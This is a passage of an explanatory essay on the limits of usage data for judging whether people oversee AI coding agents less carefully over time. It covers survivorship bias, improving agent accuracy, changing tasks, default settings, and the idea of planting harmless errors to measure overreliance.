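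Learning the value of advice and saving effort would lead to different behavior if the easiest response were usually wrong. For example, a hospital could introduce an alert that is nearly always useful but can be dismissed with one click. If clinicians accepted it more and more, they would be learning its value. Saving effort would be the more likely reason if they accepted it less often even though it stayed just as useful.

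### What usage records can't settle

Usage records can show a rise in automatic approval even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically from the first day and the other 80 never do. After a year, all 20 are still there, but 50 of the other 80 have left because the constant questions annoyed them. The share who approve automatically has risen from 20% to 40% (20 of 50), a rise as large as the one in Anthropic's figures. Following the same people from their first session to their last would solve this problem. People who gave up on an AI are also the easiest to miss in surveys and interviews.

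The AI can also change over time. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People should intervene less if the agent makes fewer mistakes. An experiment can keep the AI's accuracy constant for 50 tasks, but data from a product that improves every few weeks can't show how people's behavior changes when accuracy stays the same.

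Users may also bring different work to an AI as they gain experience with it. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and Anthropic estimates that the value of the average task rose by 27%. These figures cover all users, including new ones, so they don't show how any one person's work changed. But if experienced users give the agent different tasks, they may approve more of its work because of those tasks and not because they have lowered their standards.

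Product settings affect the records too. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people who let it run freely after a few weeks may have wanted that from the start and taken that long to find the setting. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Since then, a user who approves fewer actions by hand may simply have kept the default.

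Even a perfect record of approvals would leave out checks made elsewhere. A programmer can accept a hundred lines unread, run the tests and have a colleague review them. Anthropic can't see whether people later used or discarded the code. Clinical records can also miss cases where a doctor followed the advice. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the linked set of orders, so a doctor who dismissed it and arranged the test another way would count as having ignored it.

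Researchers cannot calculate overreliance from such data unless they know which advice was wrong. The study with dangerous commands solved this by planting errors. Employers could do the same in ordinary work, using harmless mistakes that the software withdraws once someone accepts them. If the mistakes appeared at random over several months, researchers could distinguish a decline within each working day, which a night's rest reverses, from one that continues from week to week.
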